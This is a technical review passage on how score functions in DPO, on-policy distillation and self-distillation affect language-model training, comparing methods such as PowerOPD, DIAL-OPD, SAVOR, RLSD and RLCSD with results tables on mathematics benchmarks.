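For models trained only to suppress unwanted answers, the value stayed positive throughout, and repeated suppression led steadily towards particular alternatives, as the squeezing account would suggest. With DPO the pattern depended on the prompt. On new prompts from the training distribution, the positive half produced most of the movement towards the final answers, and the negative half had no clear pull in that direction. On related prompts from another dataset, the positive half produced the movement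 at first while the negative half opposed it, and later the two exchanged roles. Wang and colleagues found this exchange in both Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B, a model from 2025.

Removing the negative half early in training lowered the win rate, even though that half was then pushing the model away from the answers it gave at the end of training. Removing the positive half late in training also lowered the win rate. Each half seems to restrain the other, which is a reason not to treat the negative updates as merely harmful.

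Gradual reweighting worked better than removal. Wang and colleagues gave the positive half more weight early in training and the negative half more weight late, keeping the total constant. This raised the average win rate over standard DPO on Pythia-2.8B, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama3-8B, each with three training runs. Early on, this schedule also reduces negative learning, as the harmful removal did, so how much negative learning remains, and for how long, appears to matter more than whether a developer reduces it at all.

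## Distillation runs that change the scale of the signal

On-policy distillation also mixes positive and negative updates, and the negative ones can be far larger. A token with a probability of 50% under the student and one in ten billion under the teacher scores −22.3. That is almost ten times the magnitude of the +2.30 for D, the low-low token in the four-token example.

These two tokens illustrate separate faults. The student gives the first token a high probability and the teacher gives it a low one, so some correction is appropriate and only its size is in doubt. Both models would rarely generate D, so even a correction in the right direction would barely change the text. Researchers have tried to fix both faults in full training runs, mostly on mathematics, in which a separate teacher scores text that the student generated.

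### Penalties without a limit

In *PowerOPD*, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, using Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters as teachers. Each run lasted 1,500 steps, and the results are averages of three runs. When the 1.7-billion-parameter student learned from the 4-billion-parameter teacher through ordinary sampled-token distillation, its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, fell at first and began to recover only after about 300 steps. The length of its responses swung widely until about step 400. Its final accuracy was 54.93%, compared with 63.12% for a student trained on the full-vocabulary signal.

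The full-vocabulary signal weights the same log-ratios by the student's probabilities, so the comparison suggests that noise from sampling single tokens causes the damage. However, the comparison is not clean. On MATH-500, the full-vocabulary student's responses averaged 4,004 tokens, close to the limit of 4,096, while the sampled-token student's averaged 1,156. On OlympiadBench, a harder test, the full-vocabulary student scored 17.62% and the sampled-token student 23.74%. Averaged over seven tests, the full-vocabulary student's advantage was 3.2 points instead of 8.2.

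The most extreme scores, which reached almost −50, came near the start of responses, where an update can do extra harm because every later token depends on the opening. Extreme scores also persisted throughout training, although this was measured by the lowest and highest score in each batch, which a single token can determine. The choice of models may partly explain the extreme scores near the start of responses. The students had only basic training on text, while the teachers had learned to follow instructions, so they may open an answer differently.

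A separate group found the same imbalance with other models. *Scaling Reasoning Efficiently via Relaxed On-Policy Distillation* measures each token's "update energy", which is roughly the square of its score times the expected squared size of the gradient on the logits. Early in training, the 1% of tokens with the most negative scores accounted for 95.9% of this energy on mathematics and 97.8% on problems with images.

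Squaring makes the imbalance look larger than it is in the scores themselves. Suppose 99 tokens score −0.1 each and one scores −10. That one token supplies 99% of the total squared score but only about half of the total absolute score. The energy figure is therefore a better measure of how noisy the updates are than of their average direction.

The student also moved away from its own earlier text quickly. On responses written by the untrained student, the average log-probability per token fell from −1.58 to −2.55 within ten steps of mathematics training, making the typical token about 38% as likely as before. Distillation is meant to cause some of this change, but a fall this fast can remove lines of reasoning before training can develop them.

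### Limiting the score after computing it

The simplest fix is to compute the log-ratio as usual and then limit it. Zhao and colleagues compared three ways of doing this against their power family, which replaces the logarithm of each of the two probabilities with a power of that probability. Clipping sets scores below −1 to −1 and scores above 1 to 1. The tanh function compresses scores smoothly into the same range. Z-scoring subtracts the batch mean from each score and divides by the batch standard deviation. The table gives accuracy in percent for the 1.7-billion-parameter student with the 4-billion-parameter teacher.

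| Score used in training | MATH-500 | Mean of seven tests |
|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio | 54.93 | 30.98 |
| Clipped log-ratio | 59.12 | 32.06 |
| Tanh of log-ratio | 59.09 | 33.94 |
| Z-score of log-ratio | 28.24 | 16.95 |
| Power, $a = 0.1$ | 59.66 | 33.89 |
| Power, $a = 1$ (probability gap) | 59.52 | 34.42 |
| Power, $a = 10$ | 59.71 | 34.01 |
| Power, $a = 100$ | 59.80 | 34.31 |
| Power, $a = 500$ | 64.53 | 36.02 |
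| Full-vocabulary signal | 63.12 | 34.16 |

In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, clipping and tanh each recovered about half of the MATH-500 gap between the sampled-token and full-vocabulary signals, and all the tested powers from 0.1 to 100 did less than one point better. These results support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that limiting the score afterwards fails and that the score has to be bounded from the start.

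The comparison also helps to separate the two faults. Clipping fixes the first by limiting penalties, but it leaves most of the second, the large scores on low-low tokens. D still scores 1, while B, which is likely under both models, scores 0.15. The probability gap fixes both faults and gives D only 0.0009. If large scores on low-low tokens did great harm once penalties were limited, the gap should win easily. It beat clipping by 0.4 points on MATH-500 and by 2.4 points on the seven-test mean, but it beat tanh by only 0.5 points on that mean, and tanh also keeps D's score well above B's.

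The power family has a clearer advantage with the 0.6-billion-parameter student. With the 4-billion-parameter teacher, the student's mean accuracy was 19.13% using the plain log-ratio, 22.49% using the best of the three repairs, 24.16% using a power of 0.1, and 25.50% using the best power.

Bounded powers also made training steadier. The gradient's overall size stayed between 0.25 and 0.35, whereas with clipping or tanh it often exceeded 10. For the larger student, the steadier gradients improved accuracy only slightly over tanh for most powers.

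### The odd success of very high powers

The highest scores in the table come from raising probabilities to the power of 500, which gives a very different signal from the probability gap. At this power, 0.9 becomes about $10^{-23}$, 0.99 becomes 0.007, and 0.999 becomes 0.61. A rise from 30% to 90% therefore adds almost nothing to the signal, while a rise from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.60. The token to which the student assigns 50% and the teacher assigns very little probability also gets no meaningful penalty.

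Zhao and colleagues attribute the gains from higher powers to removing unreliable scores on unlikely tokens. But at a power of 10, a token with a probability of 1% under either model already contributes at most $10^{-20}$, so raising the power to 500 can't improve results by suppressing tokens that are unlikely under both models. The increase mostly removes updates on tokens of moderate probability.

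Response length is another possible explanation. As the power rose from 0.1 to 500, the average response shrank from 1,900 to 1,579 tokens across the seven tests, and from 3,351 to 2,776 on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). With a limit of 4,096 tokens, a student that writes less will finish more of its answers.

The jump at a power of 500 also varied across models. With the 0.6-billion-parameter student and the 8-billion-parameter teacher, MATH-500 accuracy was 44.59% at a power of 500 and 45.49% at a power of 10. The largest gains Zhao and colleagues highlight use whichever power did best on each measure, so they overstate what a developer would get by fixing one power in advance.

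### A floor under penalties

Relaxed on-policy distillation limits only the negative scores, by putting a floor under the log-ratio:

$$c_\lambda = \frac{\log \lambda}{1-\lambda}$$

The method derives the floor from a mixture of the student and teacher, in which $\lambda$ is the student's weight. At the usual $\lambda = 0.3$, the floor is −1.72, which takes effect when the teacher's probability is less than about 18% of the student's.

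The floor is one part of a two-stage schedule. In the first stage, the method skips every token whose score falls below the floor, so the student receives no correction on the tokens where it disagrees most with the teacher. This stage lasts for 100 of the 300 steps in the main mathematics runs. In the second stage, the method brings those tokens back with a score of −1.72, but trains only on the 20% of positions where the student is most uncertain, measured by the entropy of its next-token distribution.

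This schedule doesn't specifically target low-low tokens. The second stage may even select more of them, because a student that spreads its probability over many options often picks one with a low probability.

The schedule still improved training. *Scaling Reasoning Efficiently via Relaxed On-Policy Distillation* reports results for a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with two different teachers:

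| Training | Mean of six tests, Skywork teacher | Mean of six tests, Phi-4 teacher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| Ordinary on-policy distillation | 54.4 | 35.1 |
| Relaxed on-policy distillation | 57.1 | 47.0 |

The Phi-4 teacher belongs to a different model family and divides text into different tokens, so its probabilities are further from the student's. Ordinary distillation from it left the student worse than it was without training. This would be expected if unlimited penalties were the problem, but the comparison changes both the floor and the selection of tokens, so it can't show how much the floor contributed.

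The method also improved results outside mathematics text. On six tests with images, it raised a 3-billion-parameter student's average from 48.99% to 52.18%. In a task where the student could zoom in on parts of an image, the method raised the average from 63.27% to 65.75%.

### A target between student and teacher

TOP-D, short for Trust Region Policy Distillation, scores each token against a mixture of the student's probability $p$ and the teacher's probability $q$, as *SAVOR* describes:

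$$\log \frac{(1-\alpha)p + \alpha q}{p} = \log\left(1 - \alpha + \alpha \frac{q}{p}\right)$$

With a teacher share $\alpha$ of 0.3, the floor is $\log 0.7$, or about −0.36. The next table compares the rules on three tokens. B has a student probability of 30% and a teacher probability of 35%. For D, these are 0.01% and 0.1%, and for a token that the teacher rejects, they are 50% and $10^{-10}$.

| Rule | B | D | Rejected token |
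|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio | 0.15 | 2.30 | −22.3 |
| Clipping at ±1 | 0.15 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Relaxed distillation's floor, $\lambda = 0.3$ | 0.15 | 2.30 | −1.72 |
| TOP-D, $\alpha = 0.3$ | 0.05 | 1.31 | −0.36 |
| Probability gap | 0.05 | 0.0009 | −0.50 |

The mixture reduces B's score by more than two-thirds but D's by less than half. D's score was 15 times B's under the log-ratio and is 27 times B's under TOP-D. For small differences, the mixture multiplies the score by about 0.3, but for a very large ratio it only subtracts a constant. The interpolated target therefore fixes the first fault but makes the second relatively worse.

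*SAVOR* compares TOP-D with the raw log-ratio, using a 30-billion-parameter teacher and a 1.7-billion-parameter student. After 300 steps, mean accuracy on five mathematics tests was 10.50% with the raw log-ratio and 15.41% with TOP-D. The two runs also normalised their updates differently, because TOP-D worked better with its own normalisation than with the alternative. The mixture may therefore not account for the whole gain.

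SAVOR proposes choosing the teacher's share separately for each batch. The method uses the largest share that keeps an estimate of the KL divergence between the student and the mixture at or below 0.02 and keeps at least 95% of scores above about −0.5. TOP-D's constant share of 0.3 exceeded the divergence limit at every step. After choosing the share, SAVOR's method updates the student two or three times on the same batch, which raised mean accuracy to 17.78% with two updates and 19.36% with three.

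SAVOR's three-pass version processes about three times as many student tokens as TOP-D, so much of its lead may come from extra training. Shorter runs are more informative about the bound. A high constant share did better than the adaptive share when the student trained on each batch once, but worse when it trained on each batch repeatedly. So how tightly a developer should limit the target depends partly on how far each batch is allowed to move the student.

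*Scaling Reasoning Efficiently via Relaxed On-Policy Distillation* has the one comparison between putting a floor under the log-ratio and training towards a mixture. It varied $\lambda$ for its own floor and for an earlier objective that uses a similar mixture. The worst result with the floor was better than the best result with the mixture, whose accuracy dropped sharply at $\lambda = 0.7$. This may be because a floor leaves ordinary scores unchanged, whereas a mixture weakens all of them. The test did not include TOP-D.

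### Replacing low-low tokens

*DIAL-OPD* provides the most direct test of the second fault. Zhao and colleagues used a teacher with 4 billion parameters to train a student with 0.6 billion on only part of each response. They ranked the student's tokens by the absolute size of the log-ratio and kept the top 10%, 15% or 20%. They then repeated the runs, replacing each low-low token in the selection with the highest-ranked unselected token that was not low-low.

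| Share of tokens kept | Low-low share of kept tokens | Low-low share of total absolute score | MATH-500, largest log-ratios | MATH-500, low-low tokens replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20.59% | 49.80% | 25.6% | 38.4% |
| 15% | 13.49% | 41.43% | 30.4% | 37.6% |
| 20% | 10.26% | 38.01% | 34.4% | 40.8% |

Replacement helped most when low-low tokens made up the largest part of the selection. It also shortened an early period of about 350 steps in which the original runs hardly improved.

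Replacing some of the selected tokens could raise accuracy for reasons unrelated to their being low-low, so Zhao and colleagues ran a control. They removed the same number of tokens at random and replaced them with the next tokens in the ranking, whether or not those were low-low. Replacing the low-low tokens gave higher accuracy than the control at all three settings.

The control matches the number of tokens removed but not the size of their scores. By the figures for the 10% selection, the average low-low token had an absolute score 3.8 times that of the other selected tokens. Replacing low-low tokens therefore also removed many of the most extreme scores, and probably cut the total absolute score by more than a third. The gain could come from removing tokens with low probability under both models, from removing very large scores, or from both. A control that removed tokens with equally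 extreme scores but high probability under at least one model would have helped to separate these explanations.

The two faults can occur in the same token. A token is "low-low" whenever neither probability exceeds 1%, so one with a student probability of 1% and a teacher probability of $10^{-14}$ qualifies and scores −27.6. Zhao and colleagues give a similar example from a student's solution to a mathematics problem. The student wrote "serialVersionUID", an identifier from computer code, which scored −28.13. This token ranked too low by probability gap to be selected, which implies that the student had also given it a low probability. Penalizing the token is correct, but the student would rarely write it again even without the penalty.

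The students in these runs also generated their training text by sampling only from the 20 most likely tokens at each step, and only from those that together held about 95% of the probability. This excluded the least likely tokens. Unrestricted sampling would probably produce more low-low tokens, so the measured shares depend on the sampling settings as well as on the log-ratio.

### Ranking tokens by ratio or by gap

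DIAL-OPD's own ranking runs from the absolute log-ratio at $\beta = 0$ to the absolute probability gap at $\beta = 1$. The next table shows mean accuracy on seven mathematics tests for both rankings, random selection and training on all tokens.

| Student and teacher size | Share kept | Random | Largest log-ratios | Largest gaps | All tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 4B | 20% | 9.4 | 19.1 | 19.9 | 19.4 |
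| 0.6B and 4B | 40% | 17.5 | 18.4 | 24.7 | 19.4 |
| 1.7B and 4B | 20% | 10.6 | 28.8 | 34.1 | 32.1 |
| 1.7B and 4B | 40% | 27.5 | 28.4 | 35.4 | 32.1 |
| 0.6B and 8B | 20% | 9.0 | 19.5 | 22.4 | 20.0 |
| 0.6B and 8B | 40% | 19.1 | 20.6 | 24.6 | 20.0 |
| 1.7B and 8B | 20% | 27.3 | 31.7 | 33.8 | 32.9 |
| 1.7B and 8B | 40% | 31.3 | 32.6 | 34.6 | 32.9 |

Selecting the largest log-ratios beat random selection in all eight comparisons. At 20%, it led by 4 to 18 points, so large log-ratios contain useful information despite the low-low tokens among them. At 40%, the lead shrank to about one point, and selecting by the probability gap added another 2 to 7 points. In a separate comparison, selecting the largest log-ratios also beat selecting the smallest.

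Zhao and colleagues also tried ten values of $\beta$ between 0 and 2 while keeping 40% of tokens. With the 4-billion-parameter teacher, the smaller student's accuracy on MATH-500 was 35.2% at $\beta = 0$, 44.6% at $\beta = 1$ and highest at $\beta = 1.2$, with 44.8%. The larger student scored 57.0% at $\beta = 0$ and peaked at 61.8% at $\beta = 1$. The best setting is essentially the plain probability gap, though Zhao and colleagues call it moderate weighting. A setting halfway between the log-ratio and the gap did worse.

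Their analysis of 128 responses suggests why higher values of $\beta$ stop helping. When they selected 20% of tokens, the low-low share fell from 8.26% at $\beta = 0$ to 0.29% at $\beta = 1$, leaving almost none to remove. At $\beta = 2$ it was 0.02%, but the ranking also dropped tokens that one model considered likely and the other did not, and the student often has the most to learn from those disagreements.

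DIAL-OPD uses the new ranking only to choose tokens, and still scores each chosen token by its full log-ratio. The rejected token from the earlier table has a gap of 0.5, so it would almost certainly be chosen, and its penalty would still be −22.3. DIAL-OPD therefore fixes the second fault, but the first remains wherever the student assigns the token a high probability.

Even so, DIAL-OPD with $\beta = 1$ and 40% of tokens beat PowerOPD, which bounds the score on every token, by about one point for each of the four pairs. Clipping mainly fixes the first fault, and it also improves on the plain log-ratio. This may be because the two fixes overlap, since many of the largest penalties fall on tokens to which the student already gave a low probability. Zhao and colleagues did not combine DIAL-OPD's selection with a bounded score, a test that would show whether the two gains add together.

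The same experiments also tested the opposite change, amplifying the signal with the reward extrapolation that Yang and colleagues proposed. This method increases the weight on the log-ratio between the teacher and a reference model. It lowered the seven-test mean for three of the four pairs, from 32.1% to 26.5% in the worst case, and raised it from 32.9% to 33.6% for the fourth. Yang and colleagues reported gains from moderate amplification, so its benefit seems to depend on the models and the reference.

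### How much weight these results can carry

Some of the differences between runs are hard to explain. Zhao and colleagues report that training on a random 80% of tokens raised the smaller student's MATH-500 accuracy from 30.2% to 38.4%, and that every random share from 40% to 90% beat training on all tokens. They suggest that a small student can't absorb so many noisy corrections. But random selection should mainly add noise. It drops useful and useless tokens at the same rate, and the method averages over the tokens that remain, so the average update shouldn't change.

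In the main comparison, however, which used four sampled answers per problem and a longer response limit, the same student scored 35.9% on MATH-500 when trained on all tokens and 33.7% when trained on a random 40%. Training on all tokens scored higher for all four pairs in the table above. The apparent benefit of dropping tokens at random may reflect an unusually weak full-token run or the shorter response limit. The gain from replacing low-low tokens in the 10% selection is larger, at 12.8 points, but it was measured with the same short limit and one answer per problem.

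Small tests add to the uncertainty. With DIAL-OPD, the larger student solved eight of the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME at least once in 16 attempts, up from four without it (26.67% versus 13.33%).

PowerOPD and DIAL-OPD share six authors and use the same two sizes of Qwen3 student, the same teachers, the same training problems and mostly the same tests. The evidence that low-low tokens in particular do harm rests mainly on DIAL-OPD. There is broader evidence that unlimited penalties cause trouble, because relaxed on-policy distillation and SAVOR come from other groups, and relaxed distillation also covers images and tool use. Ignoring rare tokens may also work better in mathematics than in some other tasks. When Strauss and colleagues trained a student to use unfamiliar function names, it had to learn tokens that it initially gave almost no probability.

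### Direction and size

If the size of the log-ratio is unreliable, a developer could discard it and keep only its sign. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* does this with a sign-only rule, on the view that the direction of an update matters more than its size, especially on tokens where the models disagree strongly. This view conflicts less with the results above than it may seem to, because selection by log-ratio uses the size to decide which tokens to train on, while the sign-only rule determines how to update on tokens already chosen.

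Combining them would reduce the influence of low-low tokens. If every token in DIAL-OPD's 10% selection scored +1 or −1, the low-low tokens' share of the total absolute score would fall from 49.80% to 20.59%. But each would still count as much as any other selected token, so ranking by probability gap could still help.

Clipping at ±1 is close to the sign-only rule for large disagreements, because any token whose two probabilities differ by more than a factor of about 2.7 gets a score of either +1 or −1. Clipping did better than the raw log-ratio in Zhao and colleagues' runs, which suggests that the exact size of a large score adds little and may do harm. Clipping leaves smaller scores unchanged, so these runs don't test the full sign-only rule.

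The failure of z-scores seems to be stronger evidence that the signal's direction matters. Computing a z-score involves subtracting the average score, which is usually negative, so the subtraction raises every score and can turn a small penalty into a reward. Zhao and colleagues blame these reversed signs for the fall in mean accuracy from 30.98% to 16.95%.

Subtracting one constant from every score can reverse some signs, but it leaves the average policy-gradient update unchanged, because the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over the student's own distribution. Changes on other tokens offset a reversed sign on one. This holds exactly only if the student samples from its full distribution, and individual batches can still be noisy. The results also differ between teachers. With the 8-billion-parameter teacher, z-scores raised the larger student's mean from 31.85% to 33.00%,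 more than clipping (32.68%) or tanh (32.47%) did, so reversed signs can't be harmful in general.

### What production recipes compute

Developers of large models also use the sampled-token log-ratio. In *DIAL-OPD*, Zhao and colleagues name GLM-5, Kimi K3 and MiMo-V2-Flash as recent open models trained with this form of on-policy distillation. The three use it for somewhat different purposes:

- MiMo-V2-Flash learns from several teachers, each specialised in one domain.
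- GLM-5 learns from its own earlier checkpoints, to recover abilities that later training weakened.
- Kimi K3 combines experts that specialise in different domains and levels of reasoning effort.

Zhao and colleagues don't report whether any of these recipes clips the score or filters out low-low tokens. DeepSeek-V4 is harder to classify because *PowerOPD* doesn't specify whether that model's signal covers only the sampled token or the full vocabulary.

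The purpose of a recipe affects how serious the two faults are likely to be. A model and its own earlier checkpoint should agree on most tokens, so a recipe like GLM-5's probably produces fewer extreme penalties than experiments that pair a small base model with a larger, instruction-tuned teacher. The poor results with the Phi-4 teacher are consistent with this. But low-low tokens can occur even when the two models mostly agree, because a ratio of ten between two tiny probabilities is enough. None of these experiments measured how common such tokens are when the teacher is an earlier version of the student.

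## Training runs that change what is compared

In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model as the student, but its prompt also includes a worked solution, called the privileged context. The solution shows the model which answer is right, but it also makes the model's answers shorter and more assertive, and lowers the probability of words of doubt such as "Wait". The log-ratio combines the two effects, so a large score may indicate a reasoning error or only a difference in style. Other signals that compare one model under two prompts, or before and after further training, have the same problem.

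### Style words and mathematical content

Pan and colleagues measured the effect on answers to mathematics problems, using word lists to classify the tokens. Task tokens were digits, operators and mathematical terms. Style tokens were connectives, hedges, punctuation, line breaks and function words such as "the". The mean absolute log-ratio was 0.263 on style tokens and 0.083 on task tokens, so adding the solution changed a typical style token's probability by a factor of about 1.3 and a typical task token's by about 1.09.

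Style tokens and unlikely tokens are different groups. The style token "therefore" may have a probability of 40% at the start of a sentence, while a digit may have a probability of 0.01%. Pan and colleagues sorted tokens by word, not probability, so their figures don't show how far the groups overlap. But the average for style tokens is 0.263, so at most about 11% of them can have changed in probability by a factor of ten or more.

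Predictability may explain part of the difference. After "3 × 4 =", a model is almost certain to write "12" with or without a solution, and a token with a probability of 0.99 can gain at most about 0.01 in log-probability. Sentence openings are less predictable, so their log-probabilities can change more. Comparing style and task tokens of similar probability would show how much of the difference remains.

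Pan and colleagues found a similar pattern between separate models. They distilled two 4-billion-parameter teachers into separate copies of the same 1.7-billion-parameter base model. One teacher had extensive instruction training, while the other had only reinforcement learning on mathematics and wrote more like the student. The instruction-trained teacher scored higher on three mathematics tests (34.9% against 32.5%), but its student scored 15.7%, compared with 20.7% for the other teacher's student.

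With the instruction-trained teacher, the tokens with the largest KL divergence included "The" (25.3), "If", "Thus" and paragraph breaks. The divergence weights each log-ratio by the student's probability, so a value as high as 25.3 almost certainly means the teacher gave almost no probability to tokens the student was likely to produce. These style differences look more like the extreme penalties in ordinary distillation than like low-low tokens.

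### Why a student cannot match a privileged teacher

A student can also learn to mention a solution it has never seen. In *Self-Distilled RLVR*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) give an example of a self-distilled model that works through a problem and then objects that "the reference solution" is different. They found that such references became steadily more frequent over 100 training steps, while accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then fell.

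The large ratio here comes from the comparison alone, because a model is more likely to mention a reference solution when its prompt contains one.

Yang and colleagues trace the problem to information that the student lacks. Suppose a problem has two equally good solutions with different openings, and the teacher is given one at random. The student can't know which one. Its best prediction under the forward KL is the average of the teacher's two possible predictions, and the remaining loss equals the mutual information between the next token and the solution. They prove this in general and argue that the remaining loss keeps producing noisy updates, from which the model learns to associate problems with particular solutions.

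With the reverse KL the consequence can be stranger. Its loss averages the teachers' log-probabilities, so the best student is proportional to the geometric mean of their probabilities:

| Opening | Teacher with solution 1 | Teacher with solution 2 | Best student, forward KL | Best student, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 98% | 0.0001% | 49% | 4.5% |
| Y | 0.0001% | 98% | 49% | 4.5% |
| Z | 2% | 2% | 2% | 91% |

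Z becomes the student's most likely token, although neither teacher would often write it. X and Y end up less likely because each has a probability near zero under one of the teachers, and the logarithm falls without limit as its input approaches zero. If training used the probability gap as the score instead, the student would settle at the plain average of the teachers' probabilities, with 2% on Z. Both scores lead to the same equilibrium with a single teacher but not when the privileged context changes, so the choice of scale here affects where training ends as well as how it gets there. The numbers are invented, and real solutions may not differ this sharply.

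Yang and colleagues compared the full-vocabulary target with two narrower ones to see which part of the signal causes the leakage. One kept only the teacher's most likely token, and the other kept only the student's. References to an unseen solution increased in all three cases, most with the teacher's top token and least with the student's. Restricting training to tokens that were already likely under the student reduced the leakage but did not prevent it.

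### Using the ratio only for the size of an update

RLSD, the method that Yang and colleagues propose, no longer asks the student to match the teacher. A verifier, a program that checks the final answer, decides whether to reinforce or suppress the whole response, as in GRPO. The log-ratio only redistributes the update among the tokens. If the response is correct, the method multiplies each token's advantage by

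$$w_t = \frac{\pi_T(y_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t)}$$

and if the response is wrong, it uses the inverse. It then clips the multiplier to the range from 0.8 to 1.2.

Clipping almost removes the problem of probability scale. A token that rises from 0.01% to 0.1% has a ratio of 10, which clipping reduces to 1.2, while one that rises from 30% to 35% keeps its ratio of 1.17. The comparison stays the same, so style words can still receive more credit than mathematical content, but only by a limited amount. RLSD also has no target distribution to overshoot. It can give a high-ratio token at most 20% more credit than GRPO would, and only in a response that the verifier accepts.

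The settings limit the effect further. RLSD mixes the clipped multiplier with a constant 1, in equal shares at first, so the combined multiplier starts between 0.9 and 1.1. The clipped multiplier's share then shrinks to zero over the first 50 steps, after which training is ordinary GRPO.

Even so, Yang and colleagues report a clear gain from RLSD. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that takes images and text, for 200 steps and averaged its accuracy over five reasoning tests. Plain self-distillation raised accuracy from 51.49% to 52.49%, GRPO raised it to 53.86%, and RLSD raised it to 56.18%. RLSD at 200 steps also beat GRPO at 400 steps.

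A gain of 2.3 points is surprising for such a small and brief change, and Pan and colleagues did not see it in their experiments. On mathematics, RLSD scored below GRPO with all four of their models. On logic puzzles, it scored higher with two and lower with the other two. Among other differences between the experiments, Pan and colleagues used text problems and gave the teacher full solutions, whereas Yang and colleagues gave it only the final answer.

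Yang and colleagues also argue that RLSD is immune to leakage because the solution never changes the sign of a token's update. But the model's total update is a weighted sum over tokens, and the solution affects each token's weight. The solution therefore still influences the total update, although the clip keeps that influence small.

### Subtracting the score under a wrong solution

RLCSD, from Pan and colleagues, changes the comparison itself. If any worked solution makes the model write more briefly, a wrong solution should have much the same effect on style. Subtracting the log-ratio under a wrong solution from the one under a correct solution should then cancel the shared part. The student's own log-probability cancels too:

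$$e_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid \text{correct}) - \log \pi_T(y_t \mid \text{wrong})$$

An invented example shows how this differs from changing the scale:

| Token | No solution | Correct solution | Wrong solution | Log-ratio, correct to none | Log-ratio, correct to wrong | Gap, correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait" | 30% | 15% | 16% | −0.69 | −0.06 | −0.01 |
| The right number | 40% | 60% | 30% | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
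| A low-low token | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 2.30 | 2.30 | 0.0009 |

Only the measure in the last column corrects the scores of both "Wait" and the low-low token. The subtraction removes most of the score on "Wait" but doesn't change the low-low token's score. Taking the probability gap between the correct solution and no solution would reduce the low-low token's score to 0.0009 but leave "Wait" at −0.15, not far in size from the right number's 0.20.

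The full method works as follows:

1. The student writes eight responses to each problem, and a verifier marks them. The method skips problems where all eight are right or all are wrong.
2. The teacher, a frozen copy of the starting model, scores each response with a correct solution in its prompt.
3. It then scores the response with each of four wrong ones, taken from the student's other attempts. The prompt presents every solution as correct, so that only the content differs.
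4. The method averages the four probabilities, takes the logarithm and subtracts it from the log-probability under the correct solution.
5. It compresses the result to $0.5 \tanh(e_t/1.3)$, ignores values between −0.02 and 0.02, and adds the rest to the GRPO advantage without letting the sign change.

Averaging over four wrong solutions matters because mistakes vary. If a response contains one error and the wrong solution contains another, the teacher may assign low probability to the response's tokens under both prompts. When Pan and colleagues deliberately chose the least similar wrong solution, 51% of incorrect responses got an average score with the wrong sign, compared with fewer than 8% when they used four solutions. Averaging probabilities instead of log-probabilities also prevents some extreme scores. If the teacher assigns a token a probability of 40% with one wrong solution and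 one in a million with each of the other three, the average probability is about 10%, while the average log-probability corresponds to about 0.003%.

The compression limits the problem of scale but doesn't solve it. The low-low token in the table still gets a score of 0.47, about eight times that of a token that rises from 30% to 35%. The cutoff at 0.02 doesn't exclude the low-low token, because it applies to the size of the ratio, not the probability. RLCSD therefore corrects the comparison and bounds the score, but the score still depends on the proportional change in probability.

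To measure what the wrong solutions contribute, Pan and colleagues added them to three methods and changed nothing else. The table gives mean accuracy in percent for Qwen3-4B. Before training, the model scored 75.5 on mathematics and 60.1 on logic. After GRPO, it scored 77.0 on mathematics and 63.1 on logic.

| Method | Mathematics, correct solution only | Mathematics, with contrast | Logic, correct solution only | Logic, with contrast |
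|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-distillation | 76.2 | 77.2 | 61.9 | 62.8 |
| RLSD | 75.8 | 77.2 | 66.8 | 66.9 |
| RLCSD | 74.8 | 78.4 | 61.5 | 68.2 |

The contrast improved every average, but by very different amounts. Without the contrast, RLCSD did worse on mathematics than the untrained model, so its other components seem to depend on a clean signal. One of these components averages the loss over the selected tokens separately, which gives extra weight to those tokens, 20–30% of the total.

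The contrast also stopped responses from getting shorter. In mathematics training, the older self-distillation methods all reduced response length. With RLCSD, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 9,423 tokens per response in the first 50 steps and 9,617 in steps 351 to 400.

RLCSD beat GRPO by 3.3 to 7.4 points on logic across four models. Its lead was smaller on mathematics, at 1.4 points for the two smaller Qwen models, 0.5 for the largest and 0.1 for Olmo-3-7B.

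### Repulsion and the missing equilibrium

The wrong solution acts as a repulsive teacher, because the student loses credit for tokens that the solution makes more likely. Repulsion alone would be dangerous, because a student trained only to maximize the reverse KL from one teacher would put all its probability on the token to which that teacher gave the lowest probability.

Adding the attractive teacher helps, but the combined score still has no equilibrium. In ordinary distillation, the score falls to zero as the student approaches the teacher. In RLCSD, the student's term cancels and the teacher is frozen, so a token's score in a given context stays the same however likely the student makes that token. If training maximised this score alone, it would favour the token with the largest ratio between the teacher's probabilities under the two prompts.

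The verifier's advantage limits the influence of the contrast. When half of the responses to a problem are correct, the advantages are +1 and −1, and the contrast can change them by at most 0.5. Pan and colleagues also tested a version that used the contrast alone as the advantage. On Qwen3-4B, it scored 75.7% on mathematics, almost the same as the untrained model, and 62.4% on logic. They attribute the poor results to tokens whose contrast disagrees with the verifier. The lack of an equilibrium could also have contributed, but they did not measure whether high-ratio tokens came to dominate.

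Their version for plain self-distillation moves past the teacher deliberately. With teacher logits $\ell_c$ under the correct solution and $\ell_w$ under a wrong one, the student's target is

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big((1+\alpha)\,\ell_c - \alpha\,\ell_w\big)$$

This is the same amplification formula, so a large enough $\alpha$ would put most of the probability on the token with the largest ratio. This version gained about one point on each task, which shows that moderate extrapolation can help in this setting.

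### Rewarding tokens that predict the feedback

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, ask what the self-distillation score measures. Let $x$ be the problem, $y$ the response and $z$ the feedback in the teacher's prompt, such as test results or the correct answer. If the model's predictions with and without feedback are consistent with one joint distribution, Bayes' rule turns each token's score around:

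$$\log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, z, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} = \log \frac{P(z \mid x, y_{\le t})}{P(z \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The left side measures how much the feedback raises the token's probability. The right side measures how much the token raises the probability of the feedback. When we add up the scores, each numerator cancels the next denominator, leaving

$$\sum_t r_t = \log \frac{P(z \mid x, y)}{P(z \mid x)}$$

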